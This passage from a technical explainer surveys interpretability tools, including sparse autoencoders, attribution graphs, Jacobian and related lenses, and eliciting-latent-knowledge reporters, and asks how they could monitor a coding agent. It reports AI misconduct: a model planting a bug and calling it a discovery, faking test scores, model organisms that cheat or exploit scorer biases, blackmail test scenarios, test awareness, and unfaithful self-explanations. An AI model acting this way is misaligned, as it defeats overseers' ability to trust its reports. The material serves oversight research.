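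The penalty can also favour a wrong description. A single feature for "A and B together", pointing along (0.5, 0.87), would reduce the loss to 0.1. If A is "test" and B is "euro", the autoencoder might learn a feature for euro tests, and the ordinary "test" feature could be zero on a transcript full of tests. Real features are often this specific. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to law and government in Texas.

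### Writing the labels

A new feature has a number but no label. People can label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but they can't do this for millions of features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label neurons, and researchers now use the same approach on features.

The technology news site The Decoder describes the method in three steps: explain, simulate and compare. Suppose a neuron is active on the words "yen" and "won" but not on "euro". GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes the explanation "currencies". In a new session, GPT-4 receives only this explanation and some other text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activations. In this example, GPT-4 would wrongly predict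 high activation on "euro", which would lower the score. OpenAI found that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation, here perhaps to "currencies with no smaller unit".

OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, and published the results. Most of the explanations were poor. GPT-4 did worse than human labellers, and only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* then tested whether each neuron was active on all text that referred to the concept in its label, and only on that text, and whether intervening on the neuron affected how the model handled that concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how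 the model handled the concept.

Labels have improved a great deal since then. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and write descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and substituted activations predicted from the descriptions. Where the neurons were strongly active, this substitution repaired 73% of the damage it could have repaired.

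Random text makes for an easy comparison because a neuron that responds only to yen could pass with the label "money", since most random passages are about something else. An operator deciding whether an agent considered yen would need a label that is also accurate on passages about dollars and euros. The labels for learned features may be worse, since the reference descriptions that Li and colleagues used predicted activity far from perfectly, although on a different measure.

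An accurate label can still omit important information, because it usually describes what activates a neuron and not what the neuron then does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

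### Tracing a decision

Even perfect labels would only identify the active concepts, many of which have no effect on the answer. An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt contributed to each other and to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's researchers build one.

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input to the model's MLPs and predicts their output. Its features can therefore replace the MLPs' neurons. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. The researchers leave attention in place and hold it fixed, so each position draws on the same earlier positions as in the original run. They also add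 "error nodes", which supply the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoder did not predict.

With these parts fixed, the contribution of a feature *s* to a later feature *t* is a simple product:

contribution = strength of *s* × weight of the connection from *s* to *t*

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. If a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and −1 from everything else, its total input is 4, and "Texas" contributed the most.

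The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the features and connections with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explanation. They then group related features by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph has a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

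All of this describes the replacement model, which might work differently from Claude itself, so the last step is to intervene on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered Sacramento. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened while the "say a capital" features hardly changed, as expected from the graph.

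### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Graphs are most useful when they can be compared with the model's own account. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95, and the graph shows two parallel routes to this answer. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other works out only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

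Interventions mostly confirmed this. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98, which fit the original size estimate but had the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit route. The exception was suppressing the features for the final 9. By the same reasoning, this should have produced the last digit of 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91.

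The researchers then asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method taught in schools. The graph for its answer of 95 in this conversation contained the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and learning to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it developed its method of adding without reference to them. Nothing in Haiku's reply suggests an intention to mislead. A payment agent that cites accounting rules for its rounding could likewise be repeating the explanation programmers usually give.

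Another example more closely resembles a model using a hint without mentioning it in its reasoning. Haiku's written steps looked like a calculation, but from the graph, the researchers found that it had started from a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it.

The two-route description is probably not the only valid one. The interpretability company Goodfire describes a model's addition module as a set of circles, each computing the sum modulo a different number. For 6 + 8, the module separately computes 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. In both accounts the model solves several partial problems at once, but a reader of the two diagrams might not realise they show similar processes. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

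### What the graphs miss

The addition example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In a study of rhyming poems, Haiku chose candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" before starting the line, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words, and researchers can't tell which from the graph.

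Much of what is missing is reconstruction error. For the Haiku transcoder, this error was 21.7% after adjusting for the size of the activations. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model without error nodes. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those on which the model was wrong or very confident. Error nodes make the replacement match the original on any particular prompt, but nobody can interpret them, so an important step could be hidden in one.

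The same problem affects ordinary autoencoders. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the effect of replacing a model's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from a leading autoencoder of the time. The model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

Another gap is that the graph holds attention fixed, so it shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model selected it. Suppose the payment agent wrote its rounding function after attending closely to the tests and ignoring a comment about yen. The graph could show that the tests contributed to the code, but not why the model ignored the comment.

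For these reasons, a graph with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues write that their methods might catch a problem by luck but would very likely miss the computation that mattered for safety.

### Do features help with practical tasks?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a task a developer might need, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. On requests unlike the training examples, detectors built with autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Probes may do better because they can use everything in an activation, including whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

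Other researchers reached similar conclusions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) initially found autoencoders promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simple methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says its authors changed direction partly because they were disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse engineering.

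A more basic doubt is whether the features belong to the model at all. According to Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Readable labels are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that nobody has a list of a model's true features to check the autoencoder's features against. Interventions help because they test whether the model's output depends on a feature.

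Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), offer a way to reconcile the negative results with the successes. They argue that autoencoders may be inferior for acting on concepts already named, but are especially good at discovering unnamed ones. The DeepMind test involved a named concept, since the researchers knew they were looking for harmful intent and had labelled examples, whereas the yen problem called for discovering an unnamed one.

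Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score answers. Features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, although the researchers had expected them to be active only where a bias was relevant. When asked for a poem, the model often added a second poem about the task. Suppressing the bias features reduced the chance of this from about 48% to 12%. Auditors have also used autoencoders to look for a hidden objective, and developers have inspected features before releasing models. In such work, a feature with an imprecise label can still be a useful lead, because the investigator then checks it by other means.

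### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers developed autoencoders because they thought that neurons were too mixed to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had started OpenAI's labelling project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction counts as a pole.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. If that is right, the earlier example of a neuron that responds to failed tests, French surnames and closing brackets is an exception in current models.

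Part of the argument is that researchers misread the classic examples. One neuron in an early image model was famous for responding to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. Other neurons look mixed because they extend their role during training. One first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might call the neuron incoherent.

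Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. Tigges and colleagues provide firmer evidence in their follow-up. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were mixed. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, independently found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

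*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. That figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because researchers could know the main function of most neurons and still know very little about how billions of interactions between them produce a decision.

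Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read the list of neurons a large model needs for a single token, let alone for an agent's whole transcript. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each family of standard models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000.

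Neurons come with the model, so using them requires no second network to train and introduces no reconstruction error. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them and their effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Sparse autoencoders have a similar record. They are useful for exploring, but usually second best when a developer knows what to look for and has examples of it.

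### What reaches the operator

Suppose the payment company asks the developer to trace the "2" in the line of code that rounds refunds to two decimal places. The developer produces a graph with hundreds of features. The strongest include "rounding functions", "euro amounts", "unit tests" and "say a small number". The company can read these labels but still doesn't know whether the agent overlooked yen or noticed that no test covered it. As with "kill" and "humans", a list of concepts doesn't show how the model combined them. The agent might also have made the decision thousands of tokens earlier, when it first read the tests, in which case a graph of this one token would show only the decision's later effects.

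Specialists face some of the same difficulty. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs "not particularly useful" on their own and had to build an interactive display, which takes time to learn. Ameisen and colleagues used automatic labels as a starting point, but generally found labels written by people more reliable. They also found no automatic way of grouping the features that was good enough for all their cases. The published diagrams are simplifications that depend on the researchers' judgement about which features belong together and which are too obvious to show.

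An operator therefore usually receives a specialist's interpretation. One specialist might group a set of features under "careful testing" and another might group the same features under "fitting code to the tests", which would lead the company to opposite conclusions. The developer can make the interpretation easier to check by reporting an intervention in ordinary terms, such as "When we suppressed the features for euro tests, the agent handled yen correctly in 14 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 without the change." The company can understand that result without knowing what a feature is, and can ask to see the runs.

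## Lenses that turn an activation into a list of words

A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Developers don't have to name a state in advance, as they do with a probe, or label features afterwards, as they do with a sparse autoencoder. If the payment agent represented yen while it wrote the rounding function, "yen" might appear near the top of the list even though the agent never wrote the word.

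### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The simplest version is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies a model's last steps, which are a rescaling (the final normalisation), the unembedding matrix *W*ᵤ and softmax, to an activation *h* from an earlier layer:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*h*))

The result shows which tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Near the end of the model they add almost nothing, so the list makes sense. But the layers between an early activation and the output also change which direction represents which concept. The last layer's table therefore doesn't match early activations, and the list fills with fragments and unrelated words.

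*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to a small Gemma model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the lens gave "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried to fix this by training a translator for each layer to turn that layer's activation into the model's final prediction. The tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens does, but training it toward the final prediction is a drawback for someone who wants to know how the model reached its output. On a question that required a model to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the layers and pushed "Mars"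 down the list.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, the study behind the earlier swaps of "spider" for "ant" and "Spanish" for "French". The researchers measure how a tiny change to an activation at one layer changes the final-layer vectors, both at the same token position and at every later one. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian matrix. They average the tables over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

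*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*), over passages, positions *t* and positions *t′* ≥ *t*

The lens multiplies an activation by *J* before the usual last steps:

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J h*))

If *J* left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Suppose activations have only two numbers and the vocabulary has three words. The unembedding matrix gives "yen" the row (1, 0), "moss" the row (0, 1) and "tests" the row (0.5, 0.5). At some middle layer, adding 1 to the second number raises the *first* number of the final vector by 0.8 in half of the passages and 1.2 in the other half, or 1 on average. Adding 1 to the first number always lowers the second final number by 1. It also moves the first final number, but up by 0.3 in half of the passages and down by 0.3 in the rest, so that effect averages out. The rows of *J* are therefore (0, 1) and (−1, 0). For the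 activation *h* = (0.5, 2), *J h* is (2, −0.5). Leaving out the normalisation, which would not change the order here, the scores are:

| Word | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| yen | 0.5 | 2 |
| tests | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| moss | 2 | −0.5 |

The logit lens puts "moss" first because it assumes that the second number already means what it will mean at the end.

Averaging removes effects specific to one context and keeps a general tendency to make the model say a word. Including later positions also matters, because a model can look up a word before that word is likely to come next. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it looks up "basketball" as soon as it reads "Jordan". Neel Nanda gives this example in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), an independent review that Anthropic invited, and explains why the J-lens avoids the tuned lens's fault. The tuned lens trains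 a translator, which learns whatever tends to follow from thinking about basketball, including conclusions the model reaches only in later layers. The Jacobian measures only the effect of a very small extra amount of "basketball", which is too little to set off those further steps.

A developer computes *J* once per layer, and each reading then takes one matrix multiplication. A J-lens computed from ten passages gave better results than the other two lenses. Nanda's group used four passages to build one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. Building a J-lens requires the model's weights, so an operator who rents a model depends on the developer for the readings.

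On Claude, the lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they predict the next token. In the layers between, around 25 words are active at a typical position, and they can change quickly. When Claude read a series of unrelated words, only about six of those it had already read appeared in the lens's list at any given comma, so an investigator who looks at the wrong position can miss a word that was active just before it.

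The noise in early layers comes partly from the J-lens itself. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) introduces the R-lens, which changes how the derivatives pass back through the layers so that fewer errors build up. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, and the J-lens showed it at layer 14. For the token "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens had no such advantage in the smallest models tested, and its advantage was greatest in the largest.

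### What appeared in Claude's lists

In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Claude ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. When applied to Claude's activations on the fabricated results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". Claude had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions or falsehoods in material a model reads. Someone who had only the transcript might conclude instead that Claude was protecting its developer, and Nanda writes that the prompt injection explanation would not have occurred to him on a first reading.

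Other lists revealed that Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test. In the staged scenario where an email assistant can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down, the lists from early in the prompt included "fake" and "fictional", before the model had written anything. "Leverage" appeared as the model read about the executive's affair, and "survival" as it read about the shutdown.

The lens also showed signs of misconduct as it happened. During an internal coding session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug it had been asked to find, and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the list at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case that may be more useful to the payment company. When Claude read code with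 a bug that nobody had pointed out, the list contained "ERROR".

Gurnee and colleagues also studied model organisms, whose flaws they knew. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its lists as it began to answer, but almost never appeared in those of a comparison model. Another, like the one Lindsey and colleagues studied with autoencoder features, had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its lists even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The logit lens showed neither word. Nanda considers this impressive but warns that training a model organism tends to keep a narrow subject constantly active, so a goal that arose in ordinary training might show up less clearly.

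### Swapping and deleting words

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, so the researchers could swap any two words and see whether the answer changed, as they did with "spider" and "ant".

After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the planned word "fight" with "light" before Claude wrote the second line, that line ended with "morning light", so the planned word had determined the word before it as well as the rhyme.

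A single representation can also affect the answers to several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved words that were only weakly present before the swap. Because many swaps failed, a word's appearance on a list is a reason to test its influence.

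To test what the model uses these words for, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, except those for words Claude was about to say. In the most extensive version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but Claude still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

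In the blackmail scenario, the researchers deleted only the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test contributed to the good behaviour, though in most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. Nanda is less sure of the mechanism, because deleting these directions also makes the model less likely to *write* that it is in a test, and the absence of that remark may itself change how the text continues. He still expects part of the effect to be real.

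Replications on other models have had mixed results. On Qwen3.6-27B, Nanda's group reproduced the results on foreign-language prompts and misspelled words, but not those on rhymes and arithmetic. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step before it, perhaps because the questions were too easy. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The evidence for the J-lens is therefore strongest for large models, and developers should test it on each new model before relying on it.

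### The J-space is not a compartment

Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built from a few word directions, and they compare it to the "global workspace" of a theory of consciousness. Despite its name, the J-space is neither a separate part of the model nor a subspace, meaning a flat region like a line or plane through zero.

In the toy model, the word directions at the middle layer, which are the rows of *W*ᵤ multiplied by *J*, are (0, 1) for "yen", (−1, 0) for "moss" and (−0.5, 0.5) for "tests". If each activation may use only one word, in any positive amount, the J-space consists of three rays that start at zero. It is not a subspace, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its points, and adding the "yen" and "tests" directions gives (−0.5, 1.5), which is on none of the rays. If activations could use any number of words, in positive or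 negative amounts, the J-space would be the whole space.

Real models are similar, because they have far more words than an activation has numbers. The researchers usually allow up to 25 words, each in a positive amount, so the J-space is a collection of many cones. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is the activation minus that component. For the toy activation (0.5, 2), the component is (0, 2), which is pure "yen", and the remainder is (0.5, 0).

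The component is most of the activation in the toy case but only a small part of it in Claude. For vectors representing whole concepts, computed much as Lindsey computed the one for "bread", the J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance (roughly, the squared length). One could reasonably ask whether a lens that misses over 90% of a concept is reading the model at all.

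The J-space component is a small part of the activation, but it has most of the influence on what Claude can report. The researchers asked Claude to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, and they swapped the item for another in Claude's activations. When they swapped only the J-space components of the two concepts, the new item was among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped only the remainders, scaled to the same size, it was among them in 5%. On two-step questions, swapping the J-space components changed the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the remainders changed it 28% of the time. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from reactivating the word directions in later layers.

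This answers the objection for reports and multi-step reasoning, but not for everything a model does. Claude can continue a passage whose lines are about 46 characters long and break its own lines in the right place, with no number in its lists. When Claude is asked for the line length, numbers appear in the lists and it answers "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties then changes the answer to 65, but the same swap has no effect in the line-breaking task. So information can guide what a model does without appearing in the list. Gurnee and colleagues accept that misconduct might also not appear if training had made it routine enough. If the payment agent fitted its code to tests out of habit, a list without "yen" would be weak evidence that it had overlooked yen.

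### Coming words and false alarms

Since the J-lens selects directions by their effect on later text, some critics suspect that its lists partly consist of words the model may soon write. This can't explain every reading, because "spider" influenced an answer in which it never appeared, but it may explain many of them. While Opus 4.6 edited a file of test scores to fake an improvement, "realistic" appeared in its list. Gurnee and colleagues think this probably reflected an intent to make the false numbers plausible, but one critic thought the model might only have been about to use the word. An investigator can give less weight to words that soon appear in the text, but may then dismiss an intention that the model also happens to state.

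A listed word also doesn't show whether the model endorses or rejects what it names. The lens showed "leverage" and "threatening" in a scenario where the unmodified Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, so an alarm triggered by those words would have flagged a model that went on to refuse. Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lens to suggest explanations, which other methods would then have to confirm.

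One reader of the study ran a small test of this, with a plan fixed in advance. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions about counting and digit sums, each with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The reader kept only runs whose written reasoning did not mention the hint, then used the J-lens to try to tell which runs had followed it. On 282 examples with new wordings of the hint, the lens did no better than counting words in the transcript. The test covered only one property in one small model, and the reader still found the lens useful for generating hypotheses. But unlike the case studies on Claude, the test checked the lens against known answers and compared it with a simpler method, and an operator would need both kinds of evidence to use the lens as an alarm.

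### From words to phrases

The J-lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, so in the blackmail scenario it could show "black" but not "blackmail". The concepts it can name depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group found tokens meaning "what does it mean" at the ends of ambiguous sentences. Steering against those tokens made the model worse at recognising puns.

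Gurnee and colleagues offer two extensions. For the Template Lens, Claude wrote short passages that each stop just before a chosen word. The researchers averaged the activations at the ends of these passages and adjusted the result to get a direction for the word. This worked for "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", but researchers have to choose the vocabulary beforehand, and theirs had about 12,700 words. Like the tuned lens, the Template Lens also sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

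The Oracle Lens removes the fixed vocabulary. One model, the reconstructor, learns to turn any phrase into a direction like those in the Template Lens. The researchers then freeze it and train a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases for an activation. The oracle is rewarded when a positive combination of the phrases' directions comes close to the original activation. Because the reconstructor is frozen, the two models can't develop a private code in which a false phrase stands for something real. The researchers therefore suspect that invented content is less likely than with methods that train both models together. The combinations explained 31% of the variance on average, after an adjustment for how much activations normally vary in each direction.

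The phrases can express relations that a list of words leaves unclear. For a piece of faulty code, the Oracle Lens on Haiku 4.5 produced "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. When a user reported a Tylenol overdose, it produced "dosage be toxic". At most positions, though, the phrases only predicted the upcoming text. Comments on the situation tended to appear at full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages.

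*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) estimates that training an oracle for a single layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The paper's own method, Concept Lens, needs about 0.1 GPU-hours of preparation for all 52 layers it reads in Qwen3.6-27B, if a J-lens or R-lens already exists. It has the model complete high-ranking tokens such as "black" into candidates such as "black hole", with the original prompt as context. It then places each candidate in a fixed, unrelated text, derives a direction from the resulting activations, and scores that direction against the activation being studied.

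The model sees the prompt when it proposes candidates, so a plausible phrase might come from the prompt alone. The separate scoring step is meant to prevent this. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and changed only the activation, the ranking changed too. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both the consistent and the contradictory version of one puzzle, but the Concept Lens favoured "contradiction between the statements" only for the contradictory version.

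The lenses were tested on 2,400 prompts that each required an unstated concept of several tokens. Averaged over five models, the right concept ranked in the top ten 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. The figure for the Template Lens was 21.7%. When the researchers manually added the right concept to the list of candidates, the Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten at least 80% of the time on every model, so most failures came from the proposal step. If that step didn't propose "no test for yen", the phrase could not appear in a report on the payment agent, even if the activation clearly represented it.

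## Models trained to answer questions about activations

A lens might show that "yen" was active in the payment agent, but the company would rather ask, "Did the agent notice that no test covers yen?" A developer could train a second model to answer such questions from the agent's activations. Because training requires known answers, the developer would have to use questions whose answers people can check, and hope that the model also truthfully answers questions they can't check, like this one.

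### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why that hope might fail. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses a camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people.

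Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would appear to show the diamond in place, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering internally. The developer therefore adds a reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People label the right answers for break-ins simple enough to follow from start to finish, and the reporter learns to match the labels.

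Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
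| Nobody takes the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can't label the last case correctly, so the training data don't include it, and the two reporters give the same answers in every other case. If the labellers sometimes get answers wrong, the human simulator does better in training than the other reporter because it reproduces their mistakes.

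In the payment case, if a human simulator were asked whether the refund code is correct, it would answer as an engineer would after reading the transcript and seeing 212 tests pass. It would be wrong whenever the agent had represented a problem that the engineer missed.

### Why penalties do not settle it

Since the labels can't separate the two reporters, a developer might add a penalty to the training loss:

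loss = error on the labelled questions + *λ* × complexity of the reporter

Whether a complexity penalty favours the direct translator depends on the predictor. The direct translator can be simpler because it only has to find each concept in the predictor, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about what they see. But the direct translator may have to grow with the predictor, and the human simulator does not. Suppose the human simulator has a complexity of 100. If the predictor stores the diamond's position as a single number, the direct translator might have a complexity of only 20, and the penalty would select it. If the predictor represents only atoms, the direct translator also has to identify which atoms make up a diamond. Its complexity might then be 500, and the penalty would select the human simulator.

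A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although Christiano and colleagues find it more promising. A direct translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, but this gives it an advantage only if the training questions are hard enough to make simulating a person slow.

Developers could also penalise inconsistency between answers. In two nearly identical break-ins, the picture in front of the camera might tear in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, and someone comparing the two answers might notice the inconsistency. But a reporter could learn to simulate a person who makes such comparisons, and to give answers that satisfy them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy of this kind always exists, because otherwise the comparisons alone would be enough to establish the truth, though they admit that this argument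 is far from conclusive.

A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so a developer could reward reporters whose answers differ. A reporter might still earn this reward by responding to another difference between the worlds.

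These worst-case arguments show that a penalty would fail for some possible predictor, but not that it would fail for the models people actually build. We need experiments to find out what a trained reporter does in practice.

### Inserting an activation into a prompt

The earliest methods of this type, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) and SelfIE (Haozhe Chen et al., 2024), involve no training. Both insert an activation into a different prompt and let a model continue the text. A Patchscopes prompt might be "Paris: a city in France. Mozart: an Austrian composer. X:". While the model processes it, the researcher replaces the activation at "X" with one recorded from the payment agent. If that activation represents yen, the model might continue with "the currency of Japan". A SelfIE prompt asks the model to explain the inserted activation.

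This approach is limited because the model has not been trained to interpret an inserted activation in that position. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) tested several methods by giving them the last activation from each short text and asking about the text's gist and one detail. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Patchscopes scored 0.03 out of 1 and SelfIE scored 0.12.

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, fine-tunes a copy of a model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the original model's activations. Each training example consists of activations, a question and the right answer. To make one, the researchers give the original model a hidden instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. In the same comparison by Zhao and colleagues, LatentQA scored 0.48.

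### Activation Oracles

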